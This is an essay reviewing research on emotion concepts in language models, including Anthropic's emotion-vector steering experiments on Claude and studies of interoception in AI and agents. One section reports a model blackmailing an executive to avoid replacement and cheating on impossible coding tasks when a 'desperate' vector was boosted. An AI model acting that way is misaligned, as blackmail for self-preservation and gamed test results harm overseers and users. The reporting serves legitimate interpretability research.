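Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's new fence. This produced about 205,000 stories in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and to convey the emotion through the setting and through what the character did, said, thought and physically felt.

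They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each token. Models process text in a series of stages called layers, and most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the activity over each story, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
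2. Average the results over all the stories for one emotion.
3. Subtract the average for all 171 emotions, which leaves what is distinctive about this one.
4. Remove the main ways in which activity varies across emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably have nothing to do with emotion.

Suppose the model's activity consisted of three numbers instead of thousands. If the stories about fear average (6, 5, 2) and the stories about all emotions average (4, 4, 2), the difference is (2, 1, 0). If neutral conversations differ from one another mainly in the second number, the researchers set the second number of the difference to zero, which gives a fear vector of (2, 0, 0). A new passage scores high for fear if it makes the first number large.

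Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors initially reflect how Claude writes when asked for a story about an emotion such as fear. The researchers read only ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that they conveyed the right emotion. A better check used a large collection of other documents and conversations, where the passages that most activated each vector illustrated its emotion. The vectors also responded correctly to messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose phone is almost dead while someone breaks into her apartment.

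The procedure partly resembles Lindquist and colleagues' idea that an emotion word is "glue". The researchers used the word "afraid" to group 1,200 otherwise different stories, and the vector is what the model's activity has in common across them. But this grouping was the researchers' choice, so it doesn't show that the word grouped examples this way while the model was learning. The word also grouped only descriptions, including descriptions of bodily sensations.

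### Responding to a situation

To check that the emotion vectors weren't just responding to fearful vocabulary, the researchers used messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user says she has taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, for her back. As the amount went from safe to dangerous, the vectors' activity changed too.

In another version, the user says she feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, is no longer in pain, and would like help getting more. In the early layers, the dose made no clear difference. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was greatest just before Claude's reply. By then the model had apparently combined the number with what it had learned about the drug.

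But the woman who took 8,000 milligrams is not afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues think the vector's activity reflects the model's assessment of her situation and its preparation of a concerned reply. It could also reflect danger in general, for which "terrified" is the closest word on the list. Someone with the concept of fear can distinguish fear from danger, as when a toddler climbing over a balcony is in danger but may be enjoying himself.

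Two further tests suggest that the vectors track who feels what, not only whether a topic is frightening or sad. When a user wrote that she was not feeling a certain emotion, the early layers still responded to the emotion word, but the vector's activity fell almost to zero by the late layers. The researchers also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people felt different emotions. When the text later referred to one of them, that person's emotion vector became active again and the other person's stayed low. Under accounts that define a concept by its role, having an emotion concept usually requires this ability to link an emotion to whoever feels it. A story about someone who doesn't know they are in danger would test the difference between danger and fear more directly.

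Similar emotions also have similar vectors. Those for fear and anxiety are close together, as are those for joy and excitement. The direction along which the 171 vectors differ most accounts for 26% of the variation and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Both correlations are based on the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study of people. The model's emotion vectors are therefore organised around affect, which the model presumably doesn't have. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect that much simpler language software would produce a similar map from the emotion words alone. They treat the result as a check that their method worked.

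### Changing the model's choices

Stronger evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a vector to the model's activity, or subtract it, and see how the model's behavior changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They turned the 4,032 answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The researchers then repeated the questions while steering the model as it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Strengthening the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would raise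 an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%, and a 303-point loss would lower it to about 15%.

Researchers steered Claude with 35 emotion vectors. Before steering, some of these vectors were more active for activities that Claude preferred, and others for activities that it avoided. The strength and direction of this link predicted how much steering with a vector raised or lowered an activity's preference score, with a correlation of 0.85.

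The vectors therefore affect what the model chooses. But the experiment can't show that the model distinguishes one unpleasant emotion from another when it chooses, because a general sense of good and bad would give much the same result. The two-year-olds who put sad and frightened faces in the box for angry ones have at least that general sense.

Another experiment gives better evidence that these representations encode more than pleasantness. The researchers had an earlier version of the model play an AI system called Alex, which learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model act more like a desperate person, raising the rate to 72%, while weakening it lowered the rate to 0%. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad"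 made blackmail less common, though they should have had opposite effects if only pleasantness mattered. Strengthening "angry" a little made blackmail more common, but strengthening it a lot made it less common, because the model told the whole company about the affair, as a furious person might, and so lost its leverage.

Steering a model with an emotion vector can change what it does even when its writing stays calm. When researchers gave Claude seven programming tasks that it could not honestly complete, its rate of cheating went from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly boosted. In one case with the vector strengthened, Claude had to write a program that added up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. It wrote one that checked ten numbers for a regular pattern and guessed the total from those, and nothing in its explanation sounded desperate.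 If the model had only a concept of how people write about desperation, steering should mainly have changed the style of its writing.

Knowing that desperate people cut corners, and applying this to a programming task where nobody mentions desperation, is a large part of what the concept of desperation is for. This holds even if the model was only continuing a familiar kind of story in which desperate characters cut corners, which is probably close to the truth.

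Steering can also push activity to levels it would rarely reach otherwise. So for the blackmail scenario, the researchers compared six versions of the prompt without steering. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail, though the correlation was not perfect.

### A model that learned only from text

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has also processed images, so its vectors can't show how much a model can learn about emotions from text alone. The earlier experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative because it used RoBERTa, which learned only from text and had no later training to make it a helpful assistant. When they silenced units that tracked attributes such as pleasantness, the model became worse at judging which emotions a comment expressed.

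To ask RoBERTa whether a comment expressed an emotion such as remorse, the researchers used a string of numbers instead of an English question. They had adjusted the numbers until the model gave good answers, and the string didn't need to contain any emotion word. To find the activity that went with remorse, they gave the model this string without a comment. The units they later silenced were therefore not just units that respond to the word "remorse".

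RoBERTa also tended to be more accurate on the emotions that human raters agreed about more, with a correlation of 0.80. Li and colleagues take this to mean that it had learned people's shared understanding of emotions. A simpler explanation is that some emotions, such as gratitude, are easy for anyone to recognise in a comment, and the labels for less clear emotions contain more mistakes.

The experiment's main comparison may be flawed, because units whose activity differs between emotions may matter more for this kind of task than random units do, whatever they represent. The exception for disgusted faces is some evidence against this, since those units also differed between emotions but silencing them did no special damage.

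Li and colleagues tested whether a model understands other people's emotions, which is closer to what an emotion concept is for, but their model was small and answered only yes or no. Sofroniew and colleagues used a much more capable model, but mostly tested how its own choices change. Neither result depends on the model having a body, and Li and colleagues conclude that knowledge from language is enough, at least in principle, to tell emotions apart in context.

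### No claim of feeling, and no lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as an emotional person would and that representations of emotion concepts cause this behavior. They do not claim that it feels anything. They note that it has no heartbeat or hormones, and that the same vectors represent an emotion whether it is attributed to Claude, the user or a character in a story, whereas a person feels emotions from only one point of view.

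The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers then trained a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker had one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it identified the right emotion between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content, so the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that their methods miss. The model could also do without one by inferring someone's emotion from the earlier text whenever it is relevant.

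This is a difference between Claude and an emotional person, but it matters little to whether Claude has emotion concepts. People use the concept of fear only when it is relevant, and the vectors behave in roughly the same way.

### Concepts without emotions

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust compares the word "emotion" to "memory". A laptop has memory because it stores information for later use, though it doesn't experience anything when it retrieves a photograph. Rust thinks "emotion" can have a similar functional sense, and that the Anthropic results suggest something like emotion can exist without feelings.

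Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, also define emotions by what they do, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They say emotions have two functions. One is to interpret a situation in context, so that the same event frightens one person and excites another. The other is to reorganise how a person thinks and acts. A frightened person's attention narrows, she decides faster, and she is readier to run. Goldenberg and Gross consider these changes, which last for a while and then fade, part of the fear and not just effects of it.

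They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting, since its vectors respond to the emotional significance of a conversation. But they object to treating a consistent vector for fear as evidence of fear, because brain activity in people varies from one case of fear to the next. They think "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts" better describes what Sofroniew and colleagues found.

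The consistency may come partly from the method, however. A fear vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can be computed no matter how much the stories differ. The vector therefore doesn't show whether the model treats all cases of fear alike. The tightly clustered ratings in *Too Categorical to be Human* are better evidence that models underestimate how much cases of the same emotion vary.

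Goldenberg and Gross cite Lee and Satpute's brain-imaging study in support of variability, but its method depended on consistency because it looked for regions that responded to a word similarly from one scan to the next. If reading an emotion word produces a partly repeatable pattern in people, a repeatable vector in a model is roughly what one would expect of a concept. This supports Goldenberg and Gross's description of the vectors but weakens their use of the study.

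On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross argue that the model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token, regardless of its emotion vectors. In their view, its attention does not narrow, its decisions do not speed up, and the vectors affect what it writes only as any other feature of the context would. They are right that the sequence is fixed, but their other claims are less certain. In models of this type, which earlier words most influence the next one depends on the model's current activity, so adding an emotion vector could change that. Goldenberg and Gross don't report measuring this effect. Researchers could check whether a stronger "afraid" vector makes a model rely more on the threatening parts of a text and less on the rest, and for how long.

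In their view, emotion does not require a body, a racing heart, facial expressions or conscious feeling. Their example is a group under threat, whose shared attention narrows and whose decisions speed up although no single body contains the group's fear. The example is odd, because every member of the group has a body and is probably frightened. Still, their view is more permissive than that of constructionists, who consider bodily signals essential to an emotion.

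The paper later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Large language models do not have emotions*, according to a preprint that reuses the original title, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. The preprint describes the published argument as having the same two parts and still allowing that models might one day have emotions.

None of this counts against the model having emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross write that Claude has learned to represent such concepts, and add, "That is not nothing." In psychology, "concept" ordinarily means something close to a semantic representation that someone uses to interpret new situations. The model uses its representations this way when it treats 8,000 milligrams as alarming, whereas a dictionary represents concepts only by listing definitions. So although Goldenberg and Gross deny that Claude has emotions, they grant most of what the partial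 view says about its concepts.

### A concept of hunger in a system that never eats

Sofroniew and colleagues say that a similar method could find vectors for many other concepts, including some that don't readily apply to a language model, such as hunger and physical soreness. Hunger shows the difference between having a concept and being in the state it describes more clearly than fear does, because hardly anyone would think that a language model is hungry.

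The researchers did not test "hungry" or "sore", since neither is among their 171 words. They also name fatigue and disorientation as non-emotional human states that models presumably represent, and their list does include "tired", "sleepy", "worn out" and "disoriented". They therefore have vectors for several bodily states, although Claude has no body.

A user wrote that she had stopped talking to most people because only Claude understood her. Just before the reply, the "weary" vector was more active in the finished model than in the version before post-training. A vector's label is only the word the researchers started from, and "weary" can mean sad and resigned as well as in need of sleep. So the activity probably reflects the tone of the coming reply.

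Researchers could test a hunger vector much as they tested the drug dose. A user might write that she last ate two hours ago or twenty hours ago. The vector should be more active for the longer time, and less active if she adds that she has a stomach bug and can't face food.

On the all-or-nothing version of the hollow view, Claude would still have no concept of hunger. A defender of that view could also use this example to challenge the evidence from emotion vectors. The method should find a vector for anything Claude writes about in a recognisable way, perhaps even being weightless or being a lighthouse keeper. If a hunger vector doesn't show that a system that never eats has the concept of hunger, a fear vector doesn't show that it has the concept of fear.

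This is a good reason not to rely on the mere existence of a vector. It is a much weaker objection to tests of what the vectors do, because a model could fail those tests. A vector that made Claude more likely to write "starving" but did not respond to the time since the last meal would be as empty as the defender says. If the vector passes such tests and she still calls it empty, her view depends on the claim that a concept must include bodily instances, and that claim needs its own support.

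Hunger is a difficult case for the partial view. It feels more similar from one occasion to the next than fear does, and it usually has the same cause. Since the feeling is a large part of what cases of hunger have in common, a model that lacks the feeling should be missing more of the concept of hunger than of fear, whose cases are linked largely by the idea of threat. Yet hunger's regular cause makes it easy to predict from text alone. Pain's regular causes probably helped people who had never felt pain in the same way, since they still judged written descriptions of it normally. A model could therefore predict hunger better than fear while having less of the concept of hunger. Anyone who says that a model has "part" of a concept needs to decide whether that means part of what the concept contains or part of what it enables someone to do.

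If competent use is enough for having a concept, the model has the concept of hunger, even though it applies the concept only to others. Similarly, a male midwife can understand contractions well enough to predict and explain them without ever having one, though he has a slight advantage over the model because he has had cramps. If deference to other speakers is enough, the vector is irrelevant, and the model only has to use "hungry" as they do and accept correction.

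Hunger and fear still differ in how they apply to Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues think the emotion vectors are notable because they shape how Claude itself behaves. A stronger hunger vector might make Claude mention food, but Claude doesn't need food. Being replaced, however, is at least something like a threat to the character that the model plays. This may be a reason to think that Claude is closer to having fear than to having hunger. It isn't a reason to think that Claude has a better concept of fear than of hunger, since whether a state applies to a thinker is separate from whether she understands it.

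### Making sense of a body

For constructionists, emotion concepts serve to make sense of bodily signals and, in Barrett's version, to prepare the body for what comes next. Emotion representations in a language model steer text, which may or may not be the same function applied to text instead of a body.

In one of the Anthropic experiments, a user says that she and her partner have been married for ten years, that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately, and that they are throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow. The sentence about the party is identical in both versions. In the late layers, the "happy" vector remained less active after "hard" than after "good", even during the words about the party, and the gap was large just before Claude's reply. The model had used the context to interpret an ambiguous sentence and prepare a suitable response. This resembles Lindquist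 and colleagues' constructionist example of the unpleasant feeling before dinner. Sofroniew and colleagues also see a resemblance to constructionism, but the one they mention is that models learn emotion concepts from culture and language.

The model differs from a person in that it interprets sentences rather than bodily sensations. When someone decides that her pounding heart means danger, her body changes again, which gives her new sensations to interpret. The model also has a loop of a sort, because the words it writes become part of its input. When the researchers suppressed the "calm" vector, the model's reasoning about a programming task filled with capital letters and interruptions as it went on. But this loop contains only text, and it does not help keep a body alive.

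The nearest thing to a bodily need in the Anthropic study is a token budget, a limit on how much text the model could process in one session. During a long programming session, Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. At that point, the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less active. Rust describes this as emotion-like activity guiding Claude towards a good outcome. It also slightly resembles a brain managing a limited supply of energy, but Claude had the number as text and did not sense that it was running low. The researchers also didn't steer the model in that session, so it might have used tokens just as sparingly without the vector.

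Constructionists hold that people use emotion concepts to make sense of their own bodies and also of other people, whose faces and movements are often just as ambiguous. A text-trained model can partly make sense of others, when their bodies are described in writing. Claude was instructed to convey fear in the stories through things such as physical sensations and body language, and the resulting vector also responded to frightening passages that Claude had not written. But the model can't make sense of its own bodily signals, because it has none. If doing so is what makes something an emotion concept, the vectors are not emotion concepts, however well they steer text. Constructionists would then have to explain why a reader whose own heart beats normally is using an emotion concept when she understands a frightened character.

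## Would bodily signals supply what is missing?

If text-trained models are missing something bodily, giving a system bodily signals should improve its grasp of emotions. Training on images did not bring models' free lists closer to people's, but pictures show bodies only from outside. A few researchers have used constructionist ideas to build small systems with something more like interoception, but none of these systems is a large language model.

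### Learning categories from heartbeats, pictures and words

Tsurumaki, Hieida and Miyazawa (2024), in *Study of Emotion Concept Formation by Integrating Vision, Physiology, and Word Information*, showed volunteers 60 emotional photographs. Each picture stayed on screen for six seconds while sensors timed the volunteers' heartbeats and measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The volunteers then had 50 seconds to say, in Japanese, how they felt about the picture. They also rated how pleasant their feelings were and how stirred up they felt, but the researchers used these ratings only to check the results. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the 29 people with usable recordings.

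The method, multilayered multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation, is related to programs that sort documents by topic. It turns each viewing of a picture into counts of features, such as a pattern of heartbeats or a spoken word, and sorts the features into categories. It first sorts them at random, then reassigns them one at a time. The chance of assigning a heartbeat pattern to a category is proportional to (a + 1) × (b + 1) / (c + 128), where a is the number of other features from the same viewing already in the category, b is the number of times the same pattern appears in the category across all viewings, c is the category's total count of heartbeat patterns, and 128 is the number of possible types of heartbeat pattern.

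Suppose one category has a = 9, b = 30 and c = 100, and another has a = 4, b = 5 and c = 100. The formula gives about 1.36 for the first and 0.13 for the second, so the program is about ten times as likely to choose the first. Over many rounds, features that tend to occur together end up in the same category.

Separate parts of the model sort bodily signals, pictures and words, and another part learns which of their categories go together. A spoken word such as "scary" can therefore affect how the model sorts a racing heart. Tsurumaki and colleagues treat the resulting categories of bodily signals as the emotion concepts. They set the number of categories to four in advance, to match the possible combinations of pleasant or unpleasant with stirred up or sleepy.

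The Rand index measured how closely each model's categories matched groups based on the volunteers' average ratings. It is the share of picture pairs that both groupings treat the same way, either together or apart. Random categories would score 0.56. With skin conductance alone, the score was 0.67; with heartbeats alone, it was 0.69; and with both, it was 0.75. Adding pictures and words left it at 0.75.

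By this measure, words added nothing to the sorting. When the researchers plotted the categories, pleasantness and arousal formed visible axes for ten people with the full model but for only four without pictures and words, though they judged this by eye. The four categories are also too broad to test whether a word works as "glue". Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they would fall in the same category even if the model could tell them apart.

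After training on 45 pictures, the full model could also predict people's words about the other 15 from their bodily signals, and their bodily signals from their words. Its predictions were better than treating every possible outcome as equally likely, but a model that had learned only which words a person often uses would also have done better than that.

### Agents that exchange signs

In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) simulated two agents that learn emotion categories together. The inputs came from videos of actors portraying eight states, including fear, anger and calm. One agent received the facial movements and voices of twelve men, and the other received those of twelve women. These inputs stood in for each agent's own reactions to an event.

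Each agent also received a simulated bodily signal made of two numbers, one for pleasantness and one for arousal. The signal drifted towards a target with some random variation, the way a body settles into a new state. For fear, the target was −0.8 for pleasantness and 0.7 for arousal.

Each agent compresses its inputs into nine numbers and groups similar cases under one of nine signs. The agents then take turns proposing a sign for the same event. The listener always accepts a proposed sign that fits its internal state at least as well as its current sign does. If the proposed sign fits half as well, the listener accepts it half the time. The listener then adjusts its categories to suit the chosen signs.

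The researchers compared this selective exchange with no exchange and with accepting every proposal. In the table, 0 is the score expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Entries with two figures give one for each agent.

| | No exchange | Selective exchange | Accepting every sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the actors' emotions, face and voice only | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.19, 0.20 | 0.17, 0.15 |
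| Match with the actors' emotions, bodily signal added | 0.28, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.35 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Agreement between agents, face and voice only | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Agreement between agents, bodily signal added | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Exchanging signs helped most when the agents could reject signs that did not fit their own states. The signs changed how the agents sorted cases but had little effect on how similar the agents' underlying representations were. This fits the idea that words coordinate people's categories without making their feelings the same.

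Zhang and colleagues conclude that interoception is important for sorting emotions, but their experiment can't show this. They chose the target of each bodily signal according to the emotion the actor had been told to portray, so the signal was a noisy version of the correct label. Any other input made from the same labels would probably have helped too. They also gave every emotion its own bodily target, although constructionists deny that emotions have consistent bodily patterns.

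In one version, the agents' bodily signals differed, and happy events gave the second agent an unpleasant, sleepy signal. The two agents still agreed on signs almost as well as before, with a score of 0.49. If a machine ever had bodily signals, they might not need to resemble ours for it to use emotion words as we do, but they would have to vary with emotional events in some regular way.

### The proposal for internal regulation

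Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that AI needs two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment is interaction with the world, which robotics researchers already work on. Internal embodiment is a lasting model of the system's own internal state, which in animals includes sensing the body and keeping it stable. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports that *Neuron* published the paper in April 2026.

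They say that current models that accept images and other inputs lack this second kind. Such models can describe hunger but have never needed anything. They do not monitor an internal state over time, and information flows mainly from input to output, without the constant internal feedback found in brains. Their memories are not tied to how a body felt at the time. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude, which fits this description.

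Kadambi and colleagues argue that interoception is more than an additional type of data. An animal can tolerate large changes in what it sees, but it must keep its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits to stay alive. Training a model on heart recordings alongside photographs would miss this difference. One of their own suggestions, training models on datasets that include simulated interoceptive signals, would miss it too unless the model had to control those signals.

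UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* says an AI system's internal signals could track uncertainty, processing load and confidence, and shape what the system does over time. Kadambi and colleagues do not ask engineers to copy human biology. To test such systems, they propose simulated worlds in which energy, temperature and something like pain change over time. A system would have to rest or look for food even when that interfered with its task.

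Their main example of what goes wrong without a body is weaker than the proposal. People easily recognise a human figure from a few dots at its joints, but an early version of Google's Gemini called the dots a constellation. A later version did much better without getting a body, although it still had trouble when the picture was tilted by 20 degrees. UCLA Health attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also says that newborns can do it. Failing to recognise a figure made of dots is also weak evidence about whether a model understands fear.

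### Three things that could count as bodily signals

Researchers use the word "interoception" for signals that differ in ways that matter here.

**Recordings** are data from human bodies, such as the skin and heartbeat measurements in Tsurumaki and colleagues' study. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI assistants, distinguishes an assistant's own condition from the condition it infers in its user. Data from a watch might show an assistant that its user's heart is racing, but that data describes the user's condition, not the assistant's.

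**Status signals** describe the machine itself, such as its processor temperature or uncertainty, and may have no effect on what it does. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, calls such signals "passive telemetry" and counts a signal as interoceptive only if it helps regulate the system. The token budget in the Anthropic study was a status signal that Claude received as text.

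**Vital signals** are ones that a system must keep within limits to go on working, like the battery charge of a robot that has to get back to its charger. Candia-Rivera suggests subtracting a penalty from the system's reward when such a signal leaves its safe range:

reward = task reward − λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty matters. Candia-Rivera thinks subtracting the penalty may prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal instability, but subtraction alone doesn't ensure this. If λ is 2 and the penalty is 10, a task worth 25 still leaves a reward of 5, whereas a robot with an empty battery stops however well it was doing.

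*Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii, 2026) comes closest to modelling vital signals. Its two simulated agents each have six possible levels of energy and body temperature, and can eat, sleep, play, warm up or cool down. Eating raises energy by two levels, while playing, warming up or cooling down lowers it by one. One agent starts out preferring to be warm and the other to be cool. They exchange signs much as Zhang and colleagues' agents do, and the signs come to stand for actions such as eating or cooling down. As the agents' preferences converge on an intermediate temperature, some signs for eating come to mean sleeping.

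Nomura and colleagues call these signs emotion concepts, but a sign that means "eat" is closer to a word for a bodily need, or an instruction. The agents' needs are also unusually flexible. People can't negotiate a new body temperature the way they can agree on a room temperature. In the simulation as described, an agent that runs out of energy is in a state it does not prefer, but nothing else happens to it.

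### Which signals each view would accept

A defender of the all-or-nothing version of the hollow view should reject recordings, as she rejects novels, because the bodily instances belong to other people. Her answer about vital signals depends on why she thinks bodily instances matter. If she agrees with Barrett that emotion concepts are for running a body, a robot that must avoid overheating could have bodily instances of a sort. If she agrees with Birch that cases of fear have a feeling in common, regulating its temperature isn't enough, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the robot feels anything. Barsalou's idea of a nonhuman conceptual system for computers might accommodate even status signals.

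On the graded version of the hollow view, signals about a system's own physical state, such as battery charge and heat, could supply some of the missing component, but how much would depend on the emotion. These signals seem more relevant to exhaustion or relief than to disgust. They would help only if they changed with events that matter to the system. For example, if a processor warms up whenever it receives a long document, that heat gives the system little to connect with the word "fear".

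On the partial view, each of the three could add to what a model already knows from words. Recordings could make that knowledge more precise, for instance by showing how much faster hearts beat in panic than in worry. They would also partly answer Harnad's objection that a language model's words connect only to other words. A system that could pick out frightened people by their pulse and sweating would have another link between the word "fear" and actual fear.

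If competent use is enough to have the concept, the system needs none of these signals, though any of them might help it sort, predict or understand cases. Recordings might be the most useful, because they are about the people whose emotions the system has to understand. If deference is enough, a system already has the concept if it uses the word "fear" as its community does, and better signals would only improve its conception of fear.

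### A comparison between two models

None of these studies tests whether bodily signals add anything for a system that has already learned from a vast amount of writing about emotions. To find out, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same text and have them control identical robots doing the same tasks. One model would receive readings of its own robot's charge, heat and mechanical strain, and would have to keep them within limits. The other would receive readings replayed from a different robot, while an automatic system kept its own robot within limits. Both models would receive the same amount of data, but only the first would receive signals about the body it had to keep working.

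When a model receives bodily signals could matter. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, point out that people attach language to what they have already learned by acting in the world, while AI developers usually attach other kinds of data to what a model has already learned from language. If researchers added the signals only after training on text and found no benefit, they might have added them too late. They could test this by repeating the comparison with signals included from the start of training.

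The test should use new emotion categories, since the models have already read so much about fear. The researchers could invent two words:

- "Tavil" is the restless energy left over when someone has braced for something that doesn't happen. Its cases involve different events but are meant to feel similar.
- "Ordrem" is what someone feels when good news arrives too late to share with the person who most wanted it. Its cases share a situation but may feel quite different.

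Both models and a group of people would learn each word from a few written examples. They would then sort new stories that mention no sensations, predict what the characters will do and explain why. The people's answers would be the standard. Half the tests should swap the two words, in case their spelling hints at their meaning, as it seems to have done with "caeduseousness".

| View | Model without vital signals | Effect of vital signals |
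|---|---|---|
| Hollow, all-or-nothing | Fails on both words, apart from repeating phrases | Large gains on both, if these signals count as bodily instances |
| Hollow, graded | Learns both words, but "tavil" poorly | A clear gain, mainly on "tavil" |
| Partial | Learns "ordrem" well and "tavil" less well | Some gain on "tavil", little on "ordrem" |
| Competent use | No fixed prediction. Its performance shows how far it has the concepts. | Matters only if performance improves |
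| Deference | Has both concepts once it takes up the words and accepts correction | Irrelevant to having the concepts |

These predictions depend on treating performance as evidence of having a concept. Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view could reject that assumption, but then no result of this kind could count for or against her view. The graded and partial views would be hard to tell apart, because they differ mainly in the size of the expected gain.

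A gain should also be specific. Signals about charge and strain might help with "tavil", but they should not help much with an invented word for a kind of nausea, or with sorting legal contracts. If the model with vital signals did better at everything, controlling a robot's condition would probably have made it a better learner in general. If it did no better at anything, a constructionist could reply that a robot's signals are too unlike a person's. That reply would be reasonable, but much stronger if she had said beforehand which signals would be similar enough.

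Even a specific gain could mean only that the signals had helped the model form the concept. To check this, the researchers could switch off the signals after training and test the model again on new stories. If it still sorted cases of "tavil" well, it would no longer need the incoming signals, but it might still use stored traces of them. The researchers could look for such traces inside the model and suppress them. If that damaged the model's grasp of "tavil" but not of "ordrem", the traces would play roughly the role that constructionists give to remembered bodily instances.
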